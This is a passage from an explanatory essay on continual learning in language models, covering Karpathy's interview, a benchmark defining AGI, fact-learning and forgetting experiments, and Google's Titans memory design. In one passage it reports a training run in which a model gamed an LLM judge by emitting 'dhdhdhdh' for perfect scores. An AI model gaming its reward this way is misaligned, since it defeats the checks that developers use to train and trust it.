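Karpathy's description still holds after this correction, since a model with room for a sixtieth of what it reads can't remember most of it exactly. But the 35 million figure mostly reflects one cache design. In a comparison of newer designs, Sebastian Raschka calculates about 69 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek V3 and about 3 kilobytes for the growing part of the cache in DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. By Patel's measure, V4.1-Flash takes in about a hundredth as much from each token of context as Llama 3 did, which is hard to believe.

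Limited storage also doesn't explain why an agent can't learn one job. A thousand corrections of a hundred tokens each come to at most 1.7 million bits. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model could hold about 250 billion bits, so the corrections would need less than a thousandth of one per cent of the space. The difficulty is adding them to weights that training has already filled with other things. A user expects to correct an agent once, but models store more when facts are repeated. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites experiments in which models stored 2 bits per weight when they saw each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit when they saw it 100 times.

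Karpathy also thought that models remember too much. He had just written nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that covers every step of building a small version of ChatGPT. It trains on eight processors, and he had written his own routine for combining their results. The coding agents kept trying to replace it with the standard one. Mowshowitz had also noticed models repeatedly making the same unwanted change to match what they expected. This is a problem for relying on stored text, because an agent can have the right information in its context and still follow its training.

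Karpathy's preferred remedy was a "cognitive core", a model of perhaps a billion weights that reasons well and looks up most facts. Mowshowitz predicted that this wouldn't work, because he thinks knowledge is part of thinking well.

### Sleep, and the trouble with reflection

Patel asked whether continual learning might emerge by itself if developers trained models over many sessions and rewarded them for remembering. Karpathy was doubtful, because every session starts from the same place with an empty context window. By contrast, he said, he fills something like a context window while awake, and during sleep some of it seems to pass into the "weights" of his brain.

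Language models have no such step. He said that to build one, a developer would need a process that reviews experience at length, generates practice material from it, and trains the result into the weights. He imagined each user having a separate adapter. In the notation introduced earlier, the agent would collect experience in s during the day and move part of it into θ at night. He also expected very long context windows, but he believed that people use both methods and that models would probably need both.

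The comparison with sleep is a guess about the brain, and Mowshowitz wasn't convinced that anyone knows how this works in people. Even if the guess is wrong, the design could still work if a model can produce good practice material from its own experience, but Karpathy saw a problem with that.

Karpathy used reading a book as his example. A model in training predicts each next word, while a person treats the book as a set of prompts, argues with it, and talks it over with friends. Training a model on too many of its own written thoughts about a chapter makes it worse, because the thoughts vary so little. Each set would look fine, but Karpathy said that if you asked ten times, you would get practically the same thoughts each time, just as ChatGPT seems to have only about three jokes.

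To see how the variety disappears, suppose a model could make ten observations about a chapter but makes one of them 90% of the time, with the other nine sharing the remaining 10%. Ten attempts will include, on average, only about one of those nine. After training on these attempts, the model will rarely make any of the other eight, and the next round will narrow its range again. For the refund rule, this could mean that the model spends a night restating that refunded orders don't count as sales and never works out what follows for commissions.

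Developers could push a model towards more varied output, but Karpathy warned that it might then start using rare words or a language of its own. He first said there might be no fundamental solution, then that he wasn't sure the problem was so fundamental and hadn't run the experiments. He also suggested that AI companies had little reason to preserve variety, because most of their customers' tasks don't require it. If so, this would be one of the easier obstacles to remove once a company wanted to. Mowshowitz thought there were many things still to try, and wished Karpathy had spent another five or even fifty minutes on the subject.

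A deployed agent also has an advantage over a model that has only a book to work from. Karpathy said that people keep their thinking fresh partly by talking to others, and a deployed agent gets new documents, complaints and corrections every day. Only an experiment could show whether this new material is enough to prevent the narrowing.

### One score for a whole attempt

Reinforcement learning avoids some of this, because the model learns from results instead of its own commentary. Karpathy still called it terrible and described it as "sucking supervision through a straw", though he said everything before it had been worse. A model might make a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem, of which three reach the right answer. Training then makes every step in those three more likely, including any wrong turns before the solution.

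Knowing only whether an attempt succeeded gives a model very little information to learn from. If three attempts in a hundred succeed, each result provides about 0.2 bits on average, so all hundred provide about 19 bits. A ten-token correction from a user can contain up to 170 bits and can identify which step was wrong. A person who solves a problem also reviews the work and decides which parts went well, and Karpathy said current models had no equivalent.

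The obvious improvement is to score each step of a solution instead of only the result, but this requires a judge, and companies use another language model. In one training run Karpathy described, the scores suddenly became perfect, as if the model had solved all of mathematics. Its answers began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string the judge had never seen but gave full marks. Developers can train the judge to reject that string, but it will still have other weaknesses. Karpathy thought such a judge might be reliable for ten or twenty steps of training, but not for a hundred or a thousand.

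Karpathy's example shows how badly training can go wrong if agents learn by judging their own work, as Greenblatt had suggested they might. An agent that learns for years would take far more than a thousand steps. But the example comes from one run, and Karpathy conceded that a judge probably gets harder to fool after several rounds of repair. The example doesn't rule out Greenblatt's view that the weakness is a matter of degree.

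Karpathy knew of researchers working on methods to improve on reinforcement learning. He mentioned a Google paper from the previous day about having a model reflect on its attempts, and expected such work to lead to a major update to the learning algorithms. He said, "I think we need three or four or five more, something like that." In January 2026 Transformer reported this as a claim that the field was three to five big papers away from solving continual learning. In the October interview, however, he was counting major changes to algorithms, and he didn't say that they would solve continual learning. He had read only the abstracts of many of the papers on these methods, and hadn't seen anyone show convincingly that the ideas worked in general at the scale of a leading company, though he noted that these companies publish little.

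Karpathy said that learning to turn a text predictor into an assistant, by training it on example conversations, took two to three years. If researchers made such changes one after another, three at two years each would take six years, and five at three years each would take fifteen. His estimate of a decade falls within that range, but teams working on several changes at once could finish much sooner.

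### The cost of each nine

Karpathy got many of his intuitions from self-driving cars. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself in 1986. Around 2014 a friend at what is now Waymo took him for a ride around Palo Alto. It went perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. Eleven years later he told Patel it was still nowhere near done. Waymo had few cars on the road, he didn't think they were economical, and he believed remote staff were helping them more than passengers realised. He admitted he didn't know the details of Waymo's system and was partly guessing.

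Karpathy explained the delay as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, a second nine brings it to 99%, and a third to 99.9%. Each nine removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures, and in his experience each takes the same amount of work. He said that in about five years at Tesla his team had got through "maybe three nines or two nines", but that he didn't know the exact number. He gave no failure rates.

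Three nines in five years implies about 1.7 years per nine, and two nines implies 2.5 years. The table applies both rates to an agent that already succeeds 90% of the time. Karpathy did not do this calculation himself.

| Reliability needed | Further nines | Years at 1.7 per nine | Years at 2.5 per nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 99.9% | 2 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 99.99% | 3 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 99.999% | 4 | 6.7 | 10 |

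Only the most demanding target at the slower speed takes a full decade. An employer who would accept 99.9% could have it in 2029 or 2030. But the table starts from 90%, and an agent that learns on the job the way an intern does was not at 90% in October 2025, so these estimates leave out the time needed to get there.

Progress can also be fast even if each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. At these speeds, the failure rate halves every six to nine months. The work takes a long time only if the job needs a failure rate thousands of times lower than the demonstration's.

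### How reliable an office agent has to be

A self-driving car on a motorway has to be right the first time, but someone can check an agent's sales report before it goes out. If 90% of the agent's reports are correct and a colleague fixes nine in ten of the rest, 99% of the finished reports are correct. The firm gains a nine of reliability without improving the agent, but it has to pay for the colleague's time.

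Karpathy accepted that much software, such as a small program somebody makes for fun, doesn't need to be very reliable. He argued that serious software does, because one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people. Patel pointed out that a human driver has an accident about once in seven years, and that a coding agent would do seven years' worth of work in much less time.

The longer the task, the more reliable each step must be. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, will finish a task of 100 steps only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step it finishes 90% of the time, and at 99.99% it finishes 99%. Real agents fix some of their mistakes, so these figures are too low, but they show why an agent that impresses in a short demonstration can disappoint over a week.

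Continual learning adds a reliability problem, because each update can damage what the agent already does well. If an agent updates its weights after each of 250 working days, and each update has a 1% chance of damaging something important, the agent has an 8% chance of getting through the year undamaged. With a 0.1% chance of damage per update, this rises to 78%, and with 0.01% to 98%. A company can test each new version and go back to the old one if it finds damage, but the tests may not cover what was damaged. A method that prevents forgetting in a research paper could therefore still be several nines short of the reliability a product needs. This applies less to stored notes, which are easier to correct.

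Patel raised two further differences from driving. Self-driving developers spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which language models already have to some degree, so moving an agent into a new profession might be more like taking a finished car to a new city. Another copy of a model also costs far less than another car. Karpathy wasn't sure how much general ability the models provide, given how many gaps they still have. He fully agreed about cost, saying that working with bits is a million times easier than anything in the physical world. This is a large concession, because it removes much of what made self-driving slow to spread. He still expected law, insurance and public attitudes to cause delays, and asked what the office equivalent of people putting traffic cones on Waymo's cars would be.

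### Whether the pace will hold

Even if each extra nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, the date depends on the pace of research. Karpathy broadly expected that pace to hold steady. He had once rebuilt Yann LeCun's 1989 neural network for recognising digits. Using algorithms from the following 33 years, he quickly halved its errors, but reducing them further took ten times the data and much longer training. He concluded that progress needs improvements in every area at once, and thought the next ten years would change AI about as much as the last ten had.

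Mowshowitz considered this the most important disagreement. He wrote that AI was already speeding up AI research and would speed it up more as it improved, so he found it rather crazy to expect 2025 to 2035 to resemble 2015 to 2025. He also doubted that every component had to advance together, since a large effort on some components can make up for weakness in others.

If each nine took half as long as the one before, the four nines in the last row of the table would take 3.1 to 4.7 years instead of 6.7 to 10. The halving is invented, but it shows how much the estimate depends on assuming that every nine takes equally long. Karpathy's evidence against such acceleration was his work on nanochat, where agents had been of little use because the code was unusual. He said coding models were worst at code nobody had written before, which AI research requires, and that this was one reason his timelines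 were longer. But this evidence was one programmer's experience over about a month, and the podcaster Rob Wiblin notes that two months later Karpathy had completely reversed his low opinion of agents.

Karpathy's average draws on his experience, which counts as some evidence if he has made many similar forecasts and learned how they came out. He gave no such record, and most of the examples he dwelt on are of people who expected too much too soon, among them Geoffrey Hinton, who predicted the end of radiology as a job. But in the same interview Karpathy said he hadn't expected a little training on conversations to turn a text predictor into an assistant, and that the paper that showed it "blew my mind". Mowshowitz added that AI progress since 2018 had been massive compared with what most people expected. An average that included such cases, where progress beat expectations, would probably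 come out shorter.

Karpathy was also arguing against the timelines of people at San Francisco AI parties. He described his own as five to ten times more pessimistic, which would put theirs at one or two years. Mowshowitz, whose own circle mostly expected AGI in four to ten years, found that astonishing. Karpathy's fifteen years of watching confident predictions fail are a fair reason to doubt a forecast of AGI within a year, but they help little in choosing between five years and ten.

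## October 2025: why models cannot durably store a new fact

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), published in the same month as Karpathy's interview, tried to measure what current models lacked. It defined AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking, and divided that ability into ten domains. Long-term memory storage was the only domain in which both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero.

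### What the zero measures

The ten domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from about a century of human ability tests. They include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and working memory. Each domain counts for 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The paper describes tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand, but two graders may disagree.

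Memory storage requires a system to learn and retain new information from recent experience. Four of the ten points are for forming associations, which includes learning a user's preferences and procedures. Remembering the gist of stories and events earns three points, and exact recall earns another three. A user might ask for a summary of yesterday's novel draft, the grocery list, or a balance sheet in the format discussed that week. One task requires the system to apply a user's correction "consistently and unprompted over time", so the refund rule would suit it well.

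A model whose weights never change can't do any of this by itself once a session ends, so the zero follows almost directly from the way companies release models. But a product with a memory file could probably produce the grocery list. Memory files rely on long context windows and document retrieval, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions" because both use a strength in one area to hide a weakness in another. The paper argues that long contexts are expensive, can overload a model's attention, and fail on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context. Hou and colleagues take the opposite view, that an agent's abilities can grow through memories and skill libraries outside the weights.

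An agent that used memory files to get every sales report right would get no credit on a test that excluded them. The point about weeks of context is stronger because it implies that such agents will fail in long jobs, which researchers can check in trials.

The equal weights are also open to question. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asked whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent, however many points it scores elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues had similarly warned that a model with a total score of 90% and no memory would still have a kind of amnesia. GPT-5's score of 57% therefore doesn't mean that it could do 57% of a person's job.

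### A breakthrough of ordinary size

Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the paper, used its scores to answer Karpathy. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Khoja and Hiscott sorted advances in AI into three sizes: ordinary research and engineering, "standard breakthroughs" on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, and paradigm shifts on the scale of the pretrained Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They expected ordinary work to close every gap except continual learning, which they thought needed a breakthrough, though probably only a standard one. They also called it the gap with the most uncertain timeline.

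Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. When he later shared his essay with Hiscott, he wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in this forecast. Since a model without memory can't score more than 90%, he was also forecasting progress on memory. But a model with full marks elsewhere needs only a little over half of the memory points to pass 95%. It could reach 96% by remembering stories and lists, without learning any preferences or procedures, which is far less than Patel expected of his video editor.

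For other gaps, Khoja and Hiscott could point to a trend. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, for example, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. The memory score had stayed at zero, so they relied instead on the attention company leaders were giving the problem and on Amodei's view that existing ideas might be nearly enough. These are good reasons to expect a large effort, but they are little evidence of how hard the problem is. Experiments that train new facts into a model provide more direct evidence.

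### Repeating a new fact

*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 247 facts, such as that zorvathine, a fictional metal, melts when cooled below −10 °C. Most of the facts contradict what a model has learned about the world, so it can't guess them.

O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion weights, on either repeated statements or varied examples of a fact. The repeated statements were copies of the same sentence in two formats. The varied examples were 24 different texts that reworded the fact, asked and answered questions about it, described a consequence, or contrasted it with common knowledge. In the main experiments, the researchers trained a separate adapter for each fact and merged it into the model's weights before training the next one.

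They then asked questions that had not appeared in training. The untrained model got 4% right under lenient marking, and 91% when the fact was in its prompt.

The model learned to repeat the fact fairly easily. Even training on the same statement for 24 steps was enough for it to say what Zorvathine does when it cools. Facts needed far more exposure in the storage experiments mentioned earlier, but those models were learning enough facts to fill their capacity. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues also found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) that models learned unfamiliar facts much more slowly than examples of what they already knew. The number of exposures needed therefore depends on the method, the model and how many facts it has to learn, whereas a model with the sentence in its context window needs only one.

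### Rephrased and reversed questions

A model can repeat a fact in one form and still fail to give it in another. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught small models the capitals of invented countries, always in the form "The capital of X is Y". One model could complete that sentence for 99.5% of the countries tested, but it got none right when the prompt was written as a list item, "- Capital of X:". It still got none right after four times as much training.

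A second copy of the model had first been trained on other facts in five forms, including questions and dialogues. After the same training on the new capitals, it answered 97.7% of the list requests, although neither stage had included the list form. When the earlier facts were about currencies instead of capitals, the score was 90%, and when they matched capitals to the wrong countries, it was still 64%.

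The model that scored zero had still stored the capitals. When Jang and colleagues replaced the network's internal state just before its answer to a list request with the state that the familiar sentence produced, accuracy rose from zero to 96.3%. In a related test, ending the list request with "is" instead of a colon raised accuracy from 0.2% to 81.4%.

This weakness is probably milder in models already trained to answer many kinds of request. Qwen3-4B answered rephrased questions about Zorvathine well, even though it was trained only on the repeated statement. Varying the training prompts also helps. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), accuracy was 55% with one training prompt and over 90% with ten.

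Reversed questions were a more persistent problem. Berglund, Tong and colleagues reported in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that models trained on "A is B" failed to learn "B is A". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes their test, which used made-up celebrities such as Daphne Barrington, the director of an invented film. Where the training statements always put the name first, a model given the description was no more likely to produce the correct name than a random word.

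*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) traces this partly to models predicting each word from the ones before it. A sentence that gives the name first trains a model to predict the description from the name, but doesn't directly train it to predict the name from the description. A model might correctly describe what Zorvathine does and still be unable to name a metal that melts when cooled. O'Neill and colleagues did not include reversed questions like this.

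Different training can largely fix a model's answers to reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model that learns partly by filling in blanks, got about 80% on a reversal task where Meta's Llama got 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions while keeping names intact. These models did far better on reversed questions than ordinary ones trained with the same amount of computation.

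But the improved models may not represent the two statements as one fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared several such training methods and examined the models' internal representations. The models seemed to store the forward and reverse versions as separate entries, and they answered reversed questions only when training had explicitly made them predict the name. If this holds more widely, a developer can get the right answers by teaching each fact in both directions.

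### Using the fact

Suppose somebody asks whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. The correct answer is no, because the cold would melt it. A model that has only memorised the sentence may repeat that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C without saying whether the vessel would stay solid.

O'Neill and colleagues measured this by marking every answer twice, once leniently, accepting a statement of the relevant fact, and once strictly, requiring the right conclusion. After training on repeated statements, lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones. After training on varied examples, the difference was only 3 to 4 points.

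Training the model on the same statement for eight times as many steps did not consistently improve its answers to questions that required it to use the fact. But spending those steps on 24 different rewordings and simple recall questions reduced the difference between lenient and strict scores from 27.4 to 5.4 points. None of the 24 contained a worked example of the fact being applied, so the model hadn't simply memorised the conclusions.

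Writing two dozen versions of a fact takes very little work. This also bears on Karpathy's worry that a model's own reflections on a book vary too little to train on. But in this experiment, Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger model than Qwen3-4B, wrote the examples. A company training its best model has no stronger model to write them, so the result doesn't show whether a model can produce enough variety for itself.

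### Keeping everything else intact

Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that once a model learned unfamiliar facts, it became more likely to hallucinate, which here means giving a wrong answer to a question it used to answer correctly. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect and tested possible causes.

Researchers trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known before training. Accuracy on these other facts rose to 93% while the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training data contained no new facts, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

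A model may lose old facts when it learns new ones because it runs out of room, because it learns to give an answer even when it hasn't stored one, or because similar facts interfere with each other. To test these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a country. Some had realistic names, such as Bergadena, made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. When the model learned a million realistic names, its accuracy on real places dropped by 39 points. When it learned a million codes, its accuracy dropped by at most 4 points. If the model had run out of room, the two drops should have been about the same.

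They also tried mixtures of names and codes. With 10,000 new places, the loss grew from 2.1 to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points as the names became more like those of real cities. Their explanation treats the network as a memory in which every subject has a key, a list of numbers that represents it. After one training step on a new fact, the score of a possible answer to an old question changes by roughly

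change = η × (effect on that answer) × (k_new · k_old)

Here η is the size of the training step, and the last factor measures how much the two keys overlap. Training on "Bergadena is in Greece" also makes the model more likely to output that Milan is in Greece, because the two keys are similar. A random code overlaps very little with Milan, so training on it does almost no harm. The damage in the two-weight model also depended on how much the inputs overlapped.

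This is a problem for an agent that spends months in one job, because its lessons will often be similar. A new rule about refunds in one region is likely to have a key close to the keys of the refund rules for every other region.

Kaplan and colleagues found a remedy in self-distillation, which adds a second term to the loss:

L = L_task + λ L_distill

The first term makes the model learn the new facts. The second penalises it when its answer probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy made before this training. This cut the loss of old knowledge from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. Elastic weight consolidation, adapters and other methods that limit changes to the weights scored 78% to 84% on the old facts, against 91% for self-distillation. A small change in the weights can have a large effect on an answer, and self-distillation penalises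 that effect directly.

General abilities can suffer as well as facts. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning on new facts lowered scores for following instructions, reasoning and coding by 35 points on average, and made answers at most half as long. Its remedy was to record the original model's answers to a set of general instructions once, then keep the model close to those answers during training. Across three model families and two subject areas, this reduced the average decline on five tests from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models learned the new facts just as well.

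This is a form of replay that doesn't need the original training data, which most companies adapting somebody else's model don't have. Together with self-distillation, it overturns the impression from 2024 that a model has to lose old knowledge to learn new facts. The developer needs extra computation instead, which is a much smaller problem. But Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on all the new facts together, while an agent in a job would encounter them one after another.

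### Twenty facts in a row

O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on twenty facts in sequence, about as many as an agent would learn in a month if it learned one every working day. They then asked it about the first nineteen. Under strict marking, the model got 1% of the answers right after training on repeated statements of each fact and 46% after training on varied examples. On a different set of facts, the results were 2.9% and 36.8%.

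They also tried distillation, using a copy of the model with the fact in its prompt to train a copy without it. This retained between 13% and 31%, depending on the version. Kaplan and colleagues instead used self-distillation with a frozen copy that had not seen the new fact and served only to preserve the old ones.

Even with varied examples, the model got worse at other things. On 100 questions covering mathematics, general knowledge and formatting, its score fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. That is a small test, but almost 19 points is a lot to lose for twenty facts.

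To test how well an early fact survived later ones, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact by either method, then ten more, and then asked about the first.

| How the model learned the original fact | Ten later facts from repeated statements | Ten later facts from varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Whether the model kept a fact depended on how it learned later ones. Training on varied examples of the original fact made no clear difference. An agent therefore couldn't protect what it learned on Monday by training on it more thoroughly that day, and a week of careless training could undo much of what it had learned before.

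A written note avoids this problem. Researchers have compared fine-tuning with retrieval since at least *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023). O'Neill and colleagues more recently compared the two approaches on the same model. After being taught twenty facts through varied examples, the model scored 45.6% on questions that required it to apply an earlier fact or combine it with other knowledge. With the relevant fact back in the prompt, it scored 77.4%. The researchers supplied the right fact each time, but a real agent would first have to find it among its notes.

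### Facts the model can no longer reach

In 54 cases, the model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact by the end of the sequence. For these cases, O'Neill and colleagues measured the likelihood the model still assigned to the original sentence. Learning the fact had raised that likelihood, and in the typical case 69% of the increase remained after the later training.

Of 327 wrong answers, 69% contained material from a fact the model had learned later. Asked about Zorvathine, for example, the model might describe another invented substance. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work that similarly found that newly learned answers became more likely even in unrelated contexts.

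O'Neill and colleagues suspect that the model still stores old facts but loses access to them. They call their evidence indirect, since they haven't recovered the answers or found a mechanism. Repeating one sentence also changed the weights more than the same number of steps on varied texts. Larger changes generally cause more forgetting, so the researchers can't rule out that varied examples succeeded simply because they changed the weights less.

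Keeping the updates apart didn't help much either. They used a method that makes each new adapter respond to different directions in the model's internal data from earlier adapters. Accuracy was 46.7% with this method and 44.4% without it. The adapters had hardly overlapped before, at less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the method had little overlap to remove. Two facts can have similar keys even when their adapters use different directions, so separating the adapters may not separate the keys. The result therefore doesn't contradict Kaplan and colleagues' explanation.

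Developers can now apparently fix some of the failures with a single fact by spending more on rewordings, reversed training and a frozen copy that protects old knowledge. Nobody has adequately explained why facts become unreachable after a series of updates, or why general ability also declines. O'Neill and colleagues stopped at twenty facts and used models of at most eight billion weights. A larger model might do better, but an agent taught one lesson each working day would need about 250 updates a year. Khoja and Hiscott's single breakthrough would have to make that many updates safe, and the experiments so far are not a good basis for estimating when that will happen.

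## November 2025 to January 2026: predictions of a solution within a year, and the architectures behind them

In the three months after Karpathy's interview, forecasts of continual learning moved further apart. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that it would be solved in 2026, while Patel thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. AI researchers were also discussing two Google designs for models that change some of their own weights as they read, which many hoped would lead to a solution.

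### One year, or another five to ten

Transformer quotes Douglas as predicting that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" and that "robotics is going to start working much, much faster than people expect". The quotation doesn't include a test for either claim. Because Amodei had also sounded optimistic that summer, some people online wondered whether Anthropic knew something the rest of the field didn't.

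It is also unclear what kind of system Douglas had in mind. Shibhansh Dohare, who researches continual learning, said in the same article that people who post about AI are usually thinking of language models, while many academics mean all AI systems. A robot encounters far more kinds of situations than an agent that works only with text. An agent that permanently learned a firm's refund rules might satisfy the first group but not the second.

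Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, appeared on Patel's podcast in November 2025. According to Transformer, he agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning was a major bottleneck that researchers wouldn't remove within the next few years. That contradicts Douglas if he and Sutskever meant the same thing by continual learning, but it doesn't show whether Sutskever expected a solution near Patel's date of 2032 or much later.

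In his December essay, Patel wrote that AI companies were paying for reinforcement learning environments that teach a model to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He thought this made little sense if AGI was near, because companies wouldn't need to teach these skills in advance if models could soon learn on the job. If models couldn't, he argued, AGI wasn't close. Patel quoted the researcher Beren Millidge, who compared the practice to the era of expert systems, when companies paid specialists to turn their reasoning into program rules. Companies now pay specialists for worked examples, and Millidge concluded that models still lack the core of learning.

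Patel illustrated this with a conversation at a dinner he attended with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had to decide whether dots on a slide were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only looked like them. The researcher said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel objected that each lab prepares its slides differently, and that the next small task would need another training run. Building a run for every task would cost more than it saved, whereas a new member of the lab just learns them.

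The companies' spending is weaker evidence about when AI will learn well on the job than Patel suggests. A company that expected to have a good on-the-job learner in two years would still want to sell an agent that can use Excel now. Patel accepts that it makes sense to train models on common tools once, for all users. At most, the spending is some evidence that companies didn't expect such a learner within months.

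As in June, he expected gradual progress rather than a single moment of success. GPT-3 had shown that in-context learning works, but developers were still improving it five years later, and he thought continual learning would go the same way. He thought companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, and that it would count as progress. Human-level learning might take "another 5 to 10 years", which means about 2031 to 2036 if he was counting from that first release, or a year earlier if he was counting from December. Both ranges include his June estimate of 2032. He and Douglas both expected something to appear in 2026, but disagreed about how good it would be.

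Patel found it very implausible that companies could use their current methods to build an automated AI researcher and have it solve the problem. Such a researcher, he argued, would itself lack a basic ability that children have. A reader replied, much as Kokotajlo had argued in the summer, that AI systems could speed up ordinary research enough to do another 5 to 15 years of work in one to three.

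The reader also suggested that many copies could learn together what one agent learns too slowly. If AI systems need 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a skill, 10,000 copies gathering that experience at the same time could learn it in a tenth of the time a person would need. This could work for bookkeeping software that thousands of firms use, but it would do little for Patel's podcast, because there is only one channel to learn from. Patel expected diminishing returns even for common jobs, since the millionth consultant agent would rarely see anything important that the others had missed.

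### Titans: a small network that changes during reading

Both designs came from Google, so Douglas may not have relied on them. But they gave outsiders something to examine, which his prediction didn't.

An ordinary language model's cache of keys and values grows as the text gets longer. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, gave a model a second memory, a small neural network M whose size stays fixed. The network learns to produce a token's value when it receives the token's key. Its error on a new token xₜ, with key kₜ and value vₜ, is

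ℓ(M; xₜ) = ‖M(kₜ) − vₜ‖²

The gradient of this error, ∇ℓ, shows how the error changes with each of the network's weights. A large gradient generally means that the token didn't match what the network had stored, which the paper calls surprise. After each token, two equations update the network:

Sₜ = ηₜ Sₜ₋₁ − θₜ ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ) Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

S is the change to the weights. The step size, θₜ here, sets how strongly the new surprise counts. The momentum term ηₜ sets how much of the previous change carries over. The forgetting term αₜ is the fraction of the old memory that fades with each token.

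Suppose M is a single weight that starts at 0 and should return 2 when the key is 1. Let η be 0.5, θ be 0.2 and α be 0.1 throughout. Every token after the first has a key and value of 0, so it causes no surprise.

| Token | Gradient | Change S | Memory M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

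The memory strengthens for two more tokens after the surprise and then fades. Behrouz and colleagues added momentum because people also remember what happens just after a surprising event. But in the equations, the change that momentum carries over mostly reinforces the memory of the surprising token and doesn't record the tokens after it.

A real Titans model recomputes η, θ and α for each token, using rules it learned in ordinary training. It can therefore set α close to zero when its memory holds something worth keeping, but over a long job it would have to do so very consistently. For half of a correction to survive while the model reads another 700,000 tokens, α would have to average about one in a million, even if nothing else overwrote the correction.

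Ordinary training is an outer loop that prepares M to store things quickly, and the updates to M during reading are an inner loop. Amodei had mentioned this kind of arrangement in July. In the variant that did best on long texts, the model reads one segment at a time. It looks up related material in M, places it in front of the segment, applies normal attention to both, and then updates M from the result.

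The largest model had 760 million weights and trained on 30 billion tokens. On eight tests of language and common sense, two Titans variants averaged 52.5%, against 48.6% for an ordinary Transformer and 51.4% for the best competing design. The differences were much larger when a model had to find one item in a long text. At 16,000 tokens, the highest-scoring variant found a hidden number 98.6% of the time. DeltaNet and Mamba2, two competing designs that also compress what they read, scored 5.4% and 0%. Removing the forgetting term from the basic memory network lowered its accuracy on long texts from 92.7% to 85.6%.

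These tests measure how well a model remembers one long text. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) later classified this sort of memory as a form of in-context learning, because the network loses what it has learned once the context is gone. M might retain Monday's refund correction through a very long session, but on Tuesday it would start from its original weights. A developer could save M overnight and reload it, but the experiments don't show how well it would work after months of this.

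Google hadn't released its code, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt the design independently in *Titans Revisited*, filling in details that the original paper had left out. In a test of predicting which film a person would watch next, adding the memory raised a standard ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, but an existing system still scored slightly higher, at 0.45.

They also tested whether the memory could learn after training by freezing the rest of the model and updating only the memory on news articles. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and it slowly got worse with further passes. They suspected that the frozen parts kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the memory as it changed. Their models were small, and limited hardware forced them to split texts into pieces of 32 to 128 tokens, so a larger version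 might do better. But this test is closer to learning in deployment than finding a number in a long text is.

### HOPE: parts that change at different speeds

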